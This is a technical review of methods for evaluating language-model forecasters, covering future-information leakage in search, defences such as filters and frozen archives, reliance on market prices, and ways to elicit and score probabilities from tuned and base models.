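The hardest leak to remove comes from the search ranking, because today's search engine determines which old pages are relevant. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020. The first result had the wrong date and contained later information. The second was an article about how the Electoral College works. Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January, but Paleka and colleagues think the article matched the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on that day in 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known only during the pandemic.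 Even if every page about the institute were authentic and correctly dated, a model could infer from the selection that virology in Wuhan was about to matter. The evidence for this kind of leak is indirect, since nobody can rerun the search engine of 2018.

### How often it happens

El Lahib and colleagues collected 393 settled Metaculus questions and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They retrieved about 100 pages per question from Google, with the question's opening date as the latest date allowed, and repeated the process with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. GPT-OSS-120B then compared each page with the correct answer and rated the page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same rating for 76%, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

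| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the forecast date | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 (a major leak) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 (reveals the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On Google, information from after the forecast date appeared on about 46% of pages for dates in 2021 and 2022, but on 27% for 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. Using recent questions therefore reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

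El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores by having GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. The model scored 0.244 with nothing to read, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages rated 3 or 4. Almost all the apparent benefit of search in this experiment came from leaks.

The drop to 0.108 is larger than leakage would cause in an ordinary test. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw only the leaking pages, whereas a real search would have mixed about five of them with some 70 clean ones. If 41% of the questions in a set showed the same gain and the rest showed none, the average Brier score would improve by about 0.055. That is still more than the 0.033 by which Claude Opus 4.1 beat the base rate on later questions in the study by Li and colleagues.

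### Filtering the results with a second model

One repair is to have another model read each search result and discard those that contain later information. BLF, the forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combines this with three other layers of defence:

1. The search engine, Brave, returns only pages dated before the forecast date.
2. Gemini 3 Flash reads the results and drops those whose content is from after that date.
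3. Data tools stop at the forecast date, so the model gets share prices up to that day and Wikipedia pages as they stood then.
4. The system blocks web addresses that may show the outcome, such as the question's own page on a prediction market.

As a check, a different model, Grok-4.1-Fast, reviewed 2,272 search results. By its count, the filter caught 320 of 341 leaks but also removed 577 of 1,931 clean results. Of the 1,375 results that reached the forecasting model, 21 (1.5%) were leaks. Both models made mistakes. Gemini dropped a page about typical weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, and Grok flagged a page because the title of one link on it was dated three days after the limit.

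The audit table covers search results, but BLF can also open web addresses directly. No date filter works on pages opened this way, and the published algorithm applies the second-model filter only to searches, so the block list is the main protection. In one published example, the model was asked whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, and it opened a page on that site.

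Alur and colleagues report a similar leak rate, 1.65%, for AIA Forecaster. Their judge, also a language model, flagged 236 of 4,411 search responses. They then checked 502 responses by hand and found that the judge had caught 16 leaks, missed 9 and raised 65 false alarms. About 20% of its flags were correct, and it caught 64% of the leaks. Applying these rates to the 236 flags gives about 47 leaks caught and 26 missed, or 73 in all.

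The true leak rate may be about twice as high. The judge had flagged 16% of the hand-checked responses but only 5% of the full set, so the sample seems to contain too many flagged responses, which would overstate the judge's catch rate. Of the 421 unflagged responses in the sample, 9 (2.1%) were leaks. At that rate, the 4,175 unflagged responses in the full set would include about 89 missed leaks instead of 26, and the total leak rate would be about 3.1%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only nine missed leaks.

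Leaks can also affect many questions even when they appear in few search results. *OracleProto* reports that 1.37% of results still leaked after date limits and filtering. It allows four searches per forecast with five results each, so if leaks occurred independently, a forecast that used all 20 results would have a 24% chance of including at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, so the real share of affected forecasts may be lower, but testers should report it. When Alur and colleagues tried GPT-OSS-120B in their system, it beat every other model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.108. They then found that 17% of its search queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. An audit of one model's searches therefore does not show that another model using the same tools is free of leaks.

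Alur and colleagues also left out everything the judge had flagged, which changed AIA Forecaster's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. This suggests that the flagged leaks had little effect on the score, but it doesn't measure the effect of any leaks the judge missed. Page-by-page audits are also poorly suited to finding ranking leaks, because the selection of pages can reflect later information even when no single page contains it.

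Filtering can even overstate a model's skill by making the test easier than real forecasting. Paleka and colleagues describe a page that pointed to the wrong outcome until its publisher corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the filter removes the page altogether.

Filters on search results also don't remove outcomes stored in the model's weights. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a system that checks both the model's search results and the claims in its reasoning. The two checks together were better than either alone at keeping leakage low and accuracy high.

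### Storing the pages in advance

Paleka and colleagues suggest that testers search only Wikipedia and news sources with reliable dates instead of the live web. To prevent leaks through search rankings, they suggest using an older ranking model or a simple method based on word counts, although either may find much less useful material.

*Backtesting with LLMs* describes how the company FutureSearch captures web pages at the time it writes a question. Its research agents collect 10,000 to 20,000 web addresses per question and store their contents in a database, which later models search without internet access. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million addresses, and the second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million. El Lahib and colleagues point out that the published version of this system still had a weakness because it used live Google search to rank the stored pages.

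| Defence | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second model filters the results | Facts the filter misses, rankings | Loss of clean pages |
| Only sources with reliable dates | Rankings, unless the ranking method is old too | Fewer sources |
| Pages captured when the question is asked | Rankings, if a live search engine orders the pages | Planning months ahead |
| Frozen archive with exact timestamps | Later choices about what the archive keeps | Gaps in coverage |

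Capturing pages matches the reading material to the question best, but it works only for questions prepared in advance. A general archive can be used for any question from the period it covers.

### Hindcast, a test with a frozen archive

Ye and colleagues built the archive for *Hindcast* from 20 Reddit forums. It holds 220,943 posts and about 18.1 million comments from January 2024 to January 2026. A model can search the posts, open a post or comment, read a thread or list an author's earlier contributions. Each call includes the forecast date, and the database returns only documents created before that date. The model cannot change this rule. A small leak of later information may remain, because the archive keeps only documents with a voting score of at least 5. Votes can arrive after the forecast date, so later events may have influenced which documents were kept.

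Nine open-weight models forecast 216 Polymarket markets, of which 106 resolved yes and 110 no. Each model answered five times with the archive and five times without it. Access to the archive lowered the Brier score for eight of the nine. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Brier score without archive | Brier score with archive | Accuracy without archive | Accuracy with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
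| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | 58.7% | 51.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B was wrong more often with the archive, but its wrong answers were less confident, so its Brier score improved. Ye and colleagues describe this as better calibration. Confirming that would require a reliability curve, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates likely events from unlikely ones.

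The archive helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in factual detail beforehand. It did the most harm in entertainment, where, across eight models, it turned right answers into wrong ones 31 more times than the reverse. Nearly all of these markets asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all resolved no. The models stayed close to the low base rate and were usually right without the archive, but when they had it, they treated fans' excitement about upcoming releases as evidence for yes.

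#### What the choice of markets does to the result

Before the test, Ye and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to search the archive for evidence on both sides of each market and score how strongly the evidence supported the side that turned out to be correct. The test included only markets rated "strong". This was meant to exclude events that Reddit users had barely discussed, but it also tends to exclude events that they got wrong.

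Suppose Reddit posts favour one side in each of 100 markets and are right in 70 of them. A forecaster who gives the favoured side 70% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. If the tester keeps only the 70 markets where the posts were right, the same forecasts score 0.09 and look badly underconfident.

The real selection was less extreme, but it probably still exaggerates the average benefit of the archive. The archive ends before most of the markets closed, so the selecting model and the forecasting models could search almost the same posts. Qwen3-32B, which selected the markets, also had the largest relative improvement as a forecaster, perhaps partly because the test favoured markets whose evidence it had already interpreted correctly. The harm in entertainment is more convincing because it appeared even though the selection favoured markets where reading the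 archive helps. A fairer rule would select markets by how much people had discussed them and hide the outcome from the selecting model.

Ye and colleagues also balanced the yes and no answers, although 83% of the original markets had resolved no. The scores are therefore weak evidence about calibration on ordinary Polymarket questions.

### When news makes a forecast worse

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found a similar pattern with news articles. They gave four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 on each of six topics. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question was created. Karkar and Chopra removed articles that the date filter had missed. They measured calibration error as the average gap between forecast probability and observed frequency.

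| Topic | Average accuracy without news | Average accuracy with news | Models whose reported calibration error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 4 of 4 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 4 of 4 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 4 of 4 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 2 of 4 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 1 of 4 |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 0 of 4 |

The last column is weak evidence because, with 25 questions per topic, chance alone can produce large gaps. There also seems to be a scoring error. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence, and the researchers scored the confidence as the probability of yes. But a model that answers "no" with 0.85 confidence may mean that yes has a 15% chance. This probably happened with GPT-4.1 on geopolitics without news, where it was right 88% of the time but had a reported Brier score of 0.40. If it always gave its chosen answer at least a 50%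 chance, its worst possible score under correct scoring would be 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34.

The accuracy figures do not have this problem, and the cases show how news can mislead. Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, one model moved from no (0.34) to yes (0.54) after reading about record highs. The correct answer was no. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model switched from a correct no to yes because headlines called an increase likely. Asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, a model changed its correct answer to match news excerpts about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

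Entertainment was the worst topic both here and in *Hindcast*, although the two studies used different models, questions and sources. In both, the text that was easiest to find was largely speculation. A tester could miss this by reporting only an average over all topics, or by assuming that a model with more to read must be better calibrated.

### Copied market prices

Market prices are the most useful information a forecaster can read, but a model that just copies well-calibrated prices will also look well calibrated.

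Dominus examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, using data up to August 2026. He found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better after he corrected for multiple comparisons. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions.

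This resemblance does not prove copying. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, and half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close to the market. ForecastBench's own runs with and without the price are stronger evidence that models rely on it, because including the price improved the score in 29 of 30 cases.

Alur and colleagues separated the effects of search and price on 76 market questions from ForecastBench:

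| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.116 |
| Model and price | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model and search | 0.085 |
| Model, search and price | 0.075 |

When the model had the market price but could not search, it scored 0.103, which was worse than the price itself. A reader who saw only the model's score might mistake it for a modest forecasting success. In the runs without prices, Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market websites so that searches would not find the price there. This may not be enough, since news articles sometimes quote market odds.

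A model's forecasts may contain information missing from the market's, even when the model is less accurate. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts, AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the model, scored 0.106.

Testers should publish separate reliability curves for the model when it cannot see the market price, the model when it can, and the price alone. Only the first shows how well calibrated the model's own probabilities are. Comparing the other two shows whether the model improves on the price or just repeats it.

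## Asking a model to state a probability

A tester can get a probability from a model in several ways. The simplest is to ask for a percentage and score whatever the model writes. The tester can also average all the percentages the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. Another method is to ask for only "yes" or "no" and rescale the probabilities the model assigns to those two tokens so that they add up to 100%. The tester can also run the model many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability.

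A written percentage is the model's estimate of how likely the event is, whereas the probability of the token "yes" is how likely the model is to give that answer. If a model estimates 70% and always gives the more likely answer, it will write "yes" every time, so the token's probability can be close to 1 even though the estimate is 70%. The share of "yes" answers across repeated samples has the same problem, because 20 runs that each arrive at 70% may all end in "yes".

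The share of matching answers also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, asked Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model tuned for forecasting, 296 questions with short written answers. They ran each question ten times at each of ten temperatures. The most common answer's average share of runs fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Over most of that range, accuracy stayed near 37% and the model's written confidence near 50%. Raising the temperature can therefore roughly halve a probability estimated from agreement between runs.

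Some token-based measures are even further from the probability of an event. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a written rating from 1 to 10 with the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer. In a long answer, that average mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a confident "no" scores as high as a confident "yes".

### One question, three numbers

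Suppose a tester asks a model whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at the next meeting. When the tester asks for a percentage, the model writes 70%. When the tester asks for an immediate yes or no, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to "yes" and 0.05 to "no". The tester then runs the question 20 times, having the model reason before it answers, and it answers "yes" in 16 runs, or 80%.

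| Method | Probability | Brier score if the bank cuts | Brier score if it doesn't | Expected score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Token "yes" | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| Share of samples | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

With 20 runs, the standard error of the 80% figure is about 9 percentage points, so it is consistent with a true rate of 70%. It fits 95% less well. If reasoning made no difference and each run had a 95% chance of ending in "yes", the chance of 16 or fewer "yes" runs would be only about 1.6%.

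Of the three numbers, the tester should score the written 70%, because it is the only one the model gave as the probability of the cut, and it is the one a user would see. The other two can be scored as separate forecasting methods, each with its own reliability curve.

The tester has to make this choice before knowing the outcome. Someone who chose afterwards could report the 95% if the bank cut its rate and the 70% if it didn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average score would then be 0.149, better than the 0.21 that a forecaster who knew the true chance would get. Comparing the methods on a whole question set and reporting only the winner is a milder form of the same mistake. To find the best method, a tester should choose it on one set of questions and report its score on another. The tester also needs to fix the prompt, the temperature, the number of runs and the rule for combining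 their answers in advance.

### Averaging the numbers a model might write

Suppose a model that is about to write a percentage gives "70" a chance of 0.6, "80" a chance of 0.3 and "20" a chance of 0.1. It will usually write 70%, but the weighted average is 68%. In general, if the model gives a chance *t*ᵢ to the number *p*ᵢ, the average is

*p* = Σ *t*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *t*ᵢ

The weighted standard deviation, 17 percentage points in this example, shows how widely the possible answers are spread.

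Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, used this average in a forecasting system built on GPT-4o. The system generated 150 possible events on 15 topics, using trends extracted from about 45,000 articles published up to February 2024. They date the forecasts to February 2024 and checked the outcomes in October, about 240 days later. They discarded events that had already happened, used half of the rest to fit a rescaling of the probabilities, and tested the system on the other 72.

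The system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for plain GPT-4o and 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the calibration plots of both forecasters, events given higher probabilities came true more often, and this relationship was stronger for the full system. The full system's probabilities were too low on climate change and too high on energy, but the 72 forecasts covered 15 topics, with only about five forecasts per topic.

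This is weak evidence for the weighted average itself, because Soru and Marshall did not test the average alone. The full system also had news searches and the fitted correction, which plain GPT-4o lacked. The comparison has no base-rate forecaster either. OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024, so the probabilities must date from after February. Since the system searches a news service when it makes an estimate, it may have retrieved later news.

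### Asking about one piece of evidence at a time

Most forecasting systems give the model all the evidence at once and ask for a number. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, instead have the model judge each piece of evidence separately and leave the final probability to a formula. LEAP works in four steps:

1. It sets a starting probability from historical data if there are any. Otherwise it usually asks the model for one before showing it any evidence.
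2. It shows the model one piece of evidence at a time and asks how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer.
3. It converts these labels into likelihoods with a fixed table. Strong support, for example, means that the evidence would appear with a probability of 0.85 if the answer is true and 0.15 if it is false.
4. It combines the likelihoods with the starting probability using Bayes' rule.

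An event with a starting probability of 30% has odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. One strongly supporting article multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15 = 5.7, raising them to 2.43, or a probability of 71%. A second such article would raise the probability to 93%. This second increase would be a mistake if both articles repeated the same press release, so LEAP groups evidence by its original source and keeps one item from each group. It also queries the model about each item several times and gives the item less weight if the answers disagree.

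On a sample of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, LEAP reduced calibration error from 0.184 to 0.088 and improved the Brier score from 0.269 to 0.206. Part of this gain came from the starting probability and the extra computation. With the same starting probability and a similar amount of computation, the ordinary method's calibration error fell to 0.147. Without the grouping by source, LEAP's calibration error rose to 0.158.

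These results provide less evidence about forecasting than they appear to. Only 157 of the 347 tasks in the full benchmark are forecasts, and the rest are factual questions that Chen and colleagues rewrote as multiple-choice or numerical tasks. On the full benchmark, LEAP improved the Brier score for three of five models and made it slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Chen and colleagues argue that these two exceptions occurred because LEAP trades some Brier score for better calibration, but their calibration figures come from GPT-5.4-mini, for which both measures improved.

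### Asking the opposite question

The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the example of asking whether over half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and then whether half or fewer will be. A model that answers each question separately can easily break this rule.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 events that were open on Google's internal prediction market on 1 August 2022. The model's training text ended in July 2022. It gave the events an average probability of 25%. When the researchers reversed each question, it gave the opposite outcomes an average of 60%, which implies 40% for the original events. The two averages added up to about 86% instead of 100%, so the model tended to give low numbers whichever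 way the question was worded.

The wording of the questions changed the test result. The direct answers had a Brier score of 0.122, better than the market's 0.133, while the reversed ones scored 0.181. The published scores imply that about a quarter of the events occurred, so a habit of giving low numbers happened to suit the direct questions. When Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight to events that occurred and events that didn't, the market scored better. Averaging the two wordings would have made the answers consistent, but the result, 32%, would still have been too high.

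Later models were also inconsistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested OpenAI's o1-mini on questions about events after its cutoff. A pair of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%, so 2% for an event and 94% for its opposite would also fail. The model failed on 58% of pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of pairs from news articles. It failed about as often when the second question was a paraphrase of the first.

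A model that always answers 50% passes both consistency tests, so passing them is not evidence of calibration. When researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to be more consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but their accuracy did not reliably improve.

More recent results suggest that wording matters less for a model's overall calibration. Yang and colleagues found that most models' calibration stayed stable when they varied the prompt or the method of estimating the probability. *Automated Oracle*, by accelxr, reports that Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on four models and 100 yes-or-no questions, and that the prompts barely mattered. These findings are compatible with the failures of o1-mini, since errors on individual questions can cancel out in an average. A tester can easily check for such errors by asking a sample of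 the questions in both directions and reporting how far each pair of probabilities is from adding up to 100%.

### Round numbers

Models rarely use the whole scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases but was right in only 79% of those. The questions had known answers, so the most common numbers may differ for forecasts.

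Rounding alone barely worsens a Brier score. Rounding a well-calibrated probability to the nearest 10% shifts it by at most 5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score. Rounding to the nearest 5% adds at most about 0.0006. Rounding matters more at the ends of the scale, where a 2% chance of a serious event can become 0% and disappear from the forecast. Gemini's error was much larger than rounding can explain. It used 100 as a default, which reporting more decimal places would not fix.

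A coarser scale may help a little. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 20 instead, confidence distinguished right from wrong answers slightly better for every model. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers still stayed close to the top.

### Reasoning before the answer

Pratt and colleagues found that PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when they asked for a rationale first. But Sarfati and colleagues found that the written confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a newer model tuned for forecasting, was nearly the same with and without reasoning. They made the model answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. On two thirds of the main test questions, the immediate answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

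Reasoning has a larger effect on token probabilities. In the same experiment, it raised the probability of the model's leading answer on 67% of questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and made the model more confident in the same wrong answer in 72%. After a page of argument for "yes", the token "yes" may be almost certain to follow, however uncertain the event is. A tester who uses token probabilities should therefore read them before the reasoning starts or average them over many runs.

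The written reasoning also does not fully show where a probability came from. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the 8B model's prompts one at a time. In 460 cases, this moved the written probability by more than 5 percentage points, but in 107 of those cases the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between two runs.

### Combining repeated answers

A model can write a different percentage each time it runs. Averaging several answers reduces this noise, either directly or in *log-odds*, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Suppose three runs give 60%, 70% and 95%:

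| Run | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.94 |
| Average | 75% | 1.40 |

Converting the average log-odds back to a probability gives 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1.40</sup>), or 80%. This is higher than the plain average because the distance between 70% and 95% is much greater in log-odds. If the third run had given 99%, the plain average would have been only 76%, but the log-odds average would have been 88%. An answer of exactly 100% has infinite log-odds and would determine the average by itself, so testers need to cap extreme answers, for example at 1% and 99%.

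The Brier score of a plain average is always at least as good as the average Brier score of the individual runs, and the improvement equals the variance of their forecasts. In this example the improvement is 0.022, whether or not the event happens. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, tested both kinds of average with BLF, the forecasting system with four layers of defence against leakage. Averaging five runs in log-odds raised BLF's Brier Index by 1.2 points over a single run but by only 0.2 points over a plain average of five runs, and the 0.2-point difference was not statistically significant. The number of runs therefore matters more than the kind of average. The average also needs its own reliability curve, because it can be better or worse calibrated than a single answer.

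### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, rather than from the number it writes. To do this, they train a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the activations without changing the model. In experiments with series of numbers, *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used probes to recover the mean and median of a model's predictions before it had written any digits.

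Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to predict whether Eternis-Forecaster 8B's answer to a forecasting question would be right. The questions came from OpenForesight, a set of news questions, such as which court would hold a hearing, that have short written answers. The probes therefore estimate the chance that the model's own answer is correct, not the probability of an event the tester named.

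On 302 test questions with ten runs each, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the written confidence. The written numbers were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above 50%. Answers with a written confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on questions from two other news sources, although its error on the Al Jazeera questions was 0.140. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a model without this forecasting training, the error was 0.054 for a probe and 0.287 for the written confidence.

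Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is mostly a failure of self-report, because the better-calibrated signal is already present inside the model. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because they trained the probe on thousands of answers marked right or wrong but didn't use those answers to correct the written numbers. The probe was also no better than the written numbers at ranking Eternis-Forecaster 8B's right answers above its wrong ones, so simply rescaling those numbers might provide the same advantage. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they rescaled the written confidence of a model trained to report it accurately, and its calibration error was 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. A fair test on forecasts would use the same training questions to fit both the probe and a rescaling of the written numbers.

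## Deriving event probabilities from a base model's text likelihoods

A tester can ask a tuned model for a percentage, but a base model only continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be more questions. However, a base model assigns a probability to any passage, including a news report about an event that hasn't happened yet. The tester can write such reports and compute the probability the model assigns to each, or have the model write them and count how many say the event happened.

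### Scoring matched passages

Suppose the question is whether a central bank will cut its interest rate in March 2027, and the model's training text ends in 2025. The tester gives the model a *dateline*, the line at the top of a news report with its place and date, set in March 2027. Two passages then compete to follow it:

- "The central bank voted on Thursday to cut its main interest rate."
- "The central bank voted on Thursday to hold its main interest rate."

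The *log-likelihood* of a passage *x*, written ℓ(*x*), is the sum of the natural logarithms of its token chances. Say the model gives −14.0 to the first passage and −14.7 to the second. These correspond to chances of about 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 2.4 million, which are tiny because so many other sentences could follow the dateline. Only their ratio matters. Normalising the two chances so that they add up to 100% gives

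P(cut) = *e*<sup>−14.0</sup> / (*e*<sup>−14.0</sup> + *e*<sup>−14.7</sup>) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.7</sup>) ≈ 67%

and 33% for "hold". It doesn't matter how improbable the model finds the dateline itself, because both passages follow the same one.

The 67% estimate is sensitive to passage length. If the first passage had one more token, and the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the passage's log-likelihood would fall by 0.69 and the estimate would drop to 50%. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens removes the penalty for length, but the resulting scores no longer represent the passages' probabilities. With 13 tokens in each passage, the difference between the scores would shrink from 0.7 to 0.05 and the estimate would drop from 67% to 51%.

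Wording matters as much as length. A reporter might write "lower" instead of "cut", or "keep unchanged" instead of "hold", and each version takes a share of the probability. The tester therefore has to add up many paraphrases. If *Y* is the set of passages that report the event and *N* the set that report its absence, then

*q* = Σ<sub>*x* in *Y*</sub> *e*<sup>ℓ(*x*)</sup> / (Σ<sub>*x* in *Y*</sub> *e*<sup>ℓ(*x*)</sup> + Σ<sub>*x* in *N*</sub> *e*<sup>ℓ(*x*)</sup>)

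Adding three paraphrases to the example, with invented scores, reverses the forecast:

| The bank voted to … | Outcome | Log-likelihood | Chance per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut its rate | Cut | −14.0 | 8.3 |
| lower its rate | Cut | −15.0 | 3.1 |
| hold its rate | No cut | −14.7 | 4.1 |
| keep its rate unchanged | No cut | −14.5 | 5.0 |
| leave its rate alone | No cut | −14.9 | 3.4 |

The "cut" passages now add up to 11.4 and the others to 12.5, so the probability of a cut falls from 67% to 48%. No listed passage may be the beginning of another, because the sum would count the longer one twice. The two lists must also cover similar shares of the ways to report their outcomes, and nobody can verify this by reading the lists.

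Dividing each passage's probability by its probability without the dateline and background cancels the advantage of common wording, but it also cancels much of the base rate, which a forecast needs. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "hold" partly because central banks usually hold rates.

### Sampling continuations

Sampling avoids the need to list paraphrases. The tester writes the dateline, a headline such as "Central bank announces rate decision" and perhaps an opening paragraph, and has the model continue the article many times. The temperature should be 1, so that each token comes up as often as its probability implies. A lower temperature exaggerates whatever is most likely. A person or another model then reads each continuation and applies the question's resolution criteria. If *k* continuations report the event and *m* report that it didn't happen, the estimate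 and its standard error are

*q* = *k* / (*k* + *m*)  and  √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*k* + *m*))

Out of 200 continuations, 60 might report a cut, 40 no change, and 100 might not mention the decision. The estimated probability of a cut is then 60 out of the 100 that report a decision, or 60%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Dividing by all 200 would give 30%, because it counts the 100 that don't mention the decision as "no".

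Sampling is inefficient for rare events. If 1% of the relevant continuations report an event, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Scoring passages is better in such cases because it can measure a very small probability even if the event never appears in a sample.

Some evidence for sampling comes from fiction. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) compared two ways of predicting how a story continues. Generating several possible continuations explained more of the variation in the actual ones than asking the model directly for their features, such as emotional tone. However, the events in a story are whatever the author writes, while news reports can differ from what happened.

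### Why the chance of a text is not the chance of an event

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process that turns events into training text. Someone writes about an event, the text appears online, and a developer collects and filters it. A passage's probability therefore combines the chance of the event with the chance that a report of it reaches the training data. For example, a plane crash leads to hundreds of articles, but most safe landings go unreported.

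Let *p* be the chance of the event. Let *r* be the number of articles to expect if it happens, divided by the number to expect reporting its absence if it doesn't. The share of articles that report the event is

*q* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

If an event has a 5% chance of occurring and an article is 20 times more likely when it does, *q* = 1 / (1 + 0.95), or about 51%. A base model that has learned the news perfectly should produce this 51%, because that is the correct probability for articles. But a reliability curve for events would make the model look badly calibrated, since events assigned 51% would happen only 5% of the time.

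Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*))

This is the same as dividing the odds by *r*. The odds at 51% are about 1.04, and dividing them by 20 gives 0.052, or a probability of 5%.

To apply the correction, the tester must know *r* for this type of event and article in the model's filtered training text. A rough guess isn't good enough. If the true ratio is 20 but the tester assumes 10, the corrected forecast is 9.5%, and if the tester assumes 40, it is 2.6%. When the training text is public, the tester can count articles about comparable past events, although cases in which nothing happened are hard to find because nobody wrote about them. Alternatively, the tester can choose the *r* that makes the average corrected forecast match the observed frequency on one set of post-cutoff questions, then test it on another.

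It is often easier to choose a type of document that appears whatever the outcome. Reporters cover a scheduled interest-rate decision whether the bank cuts or holds, so *r* should be close to 1. The same is true of elections, football matches and monthly inflation figures. For earthquakes or resignations, a weekly bulletin is a better starting point than a breaking-news report because it comes out whether or not one occurs. The opening also has to be neutral, unlike "Rescue workers searched through the night", which implies a disaster.

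### Testing whether the model treats the date as the present

Both procedures assume that a model given a 2027 dateline will continue the text as if it were 2027. The most relevant evidence comes from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models the words "In 1960 there", varied the year, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). They defined the model's implicit current year as the first year for which the past tense was less likely. On average, these five words accounted for over 90% of the next-token probability, so the test covers most of what the model predicts.

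Across 13 base models, the implicit year differed from the year of the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. An older method, based on the month whose Wikipedia text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. When van Adrichem and colleagues added months to the prompt, the average error fell slightly to 0.75 years, but the estimate for OLMo2-7B was January 2029, five years too late.

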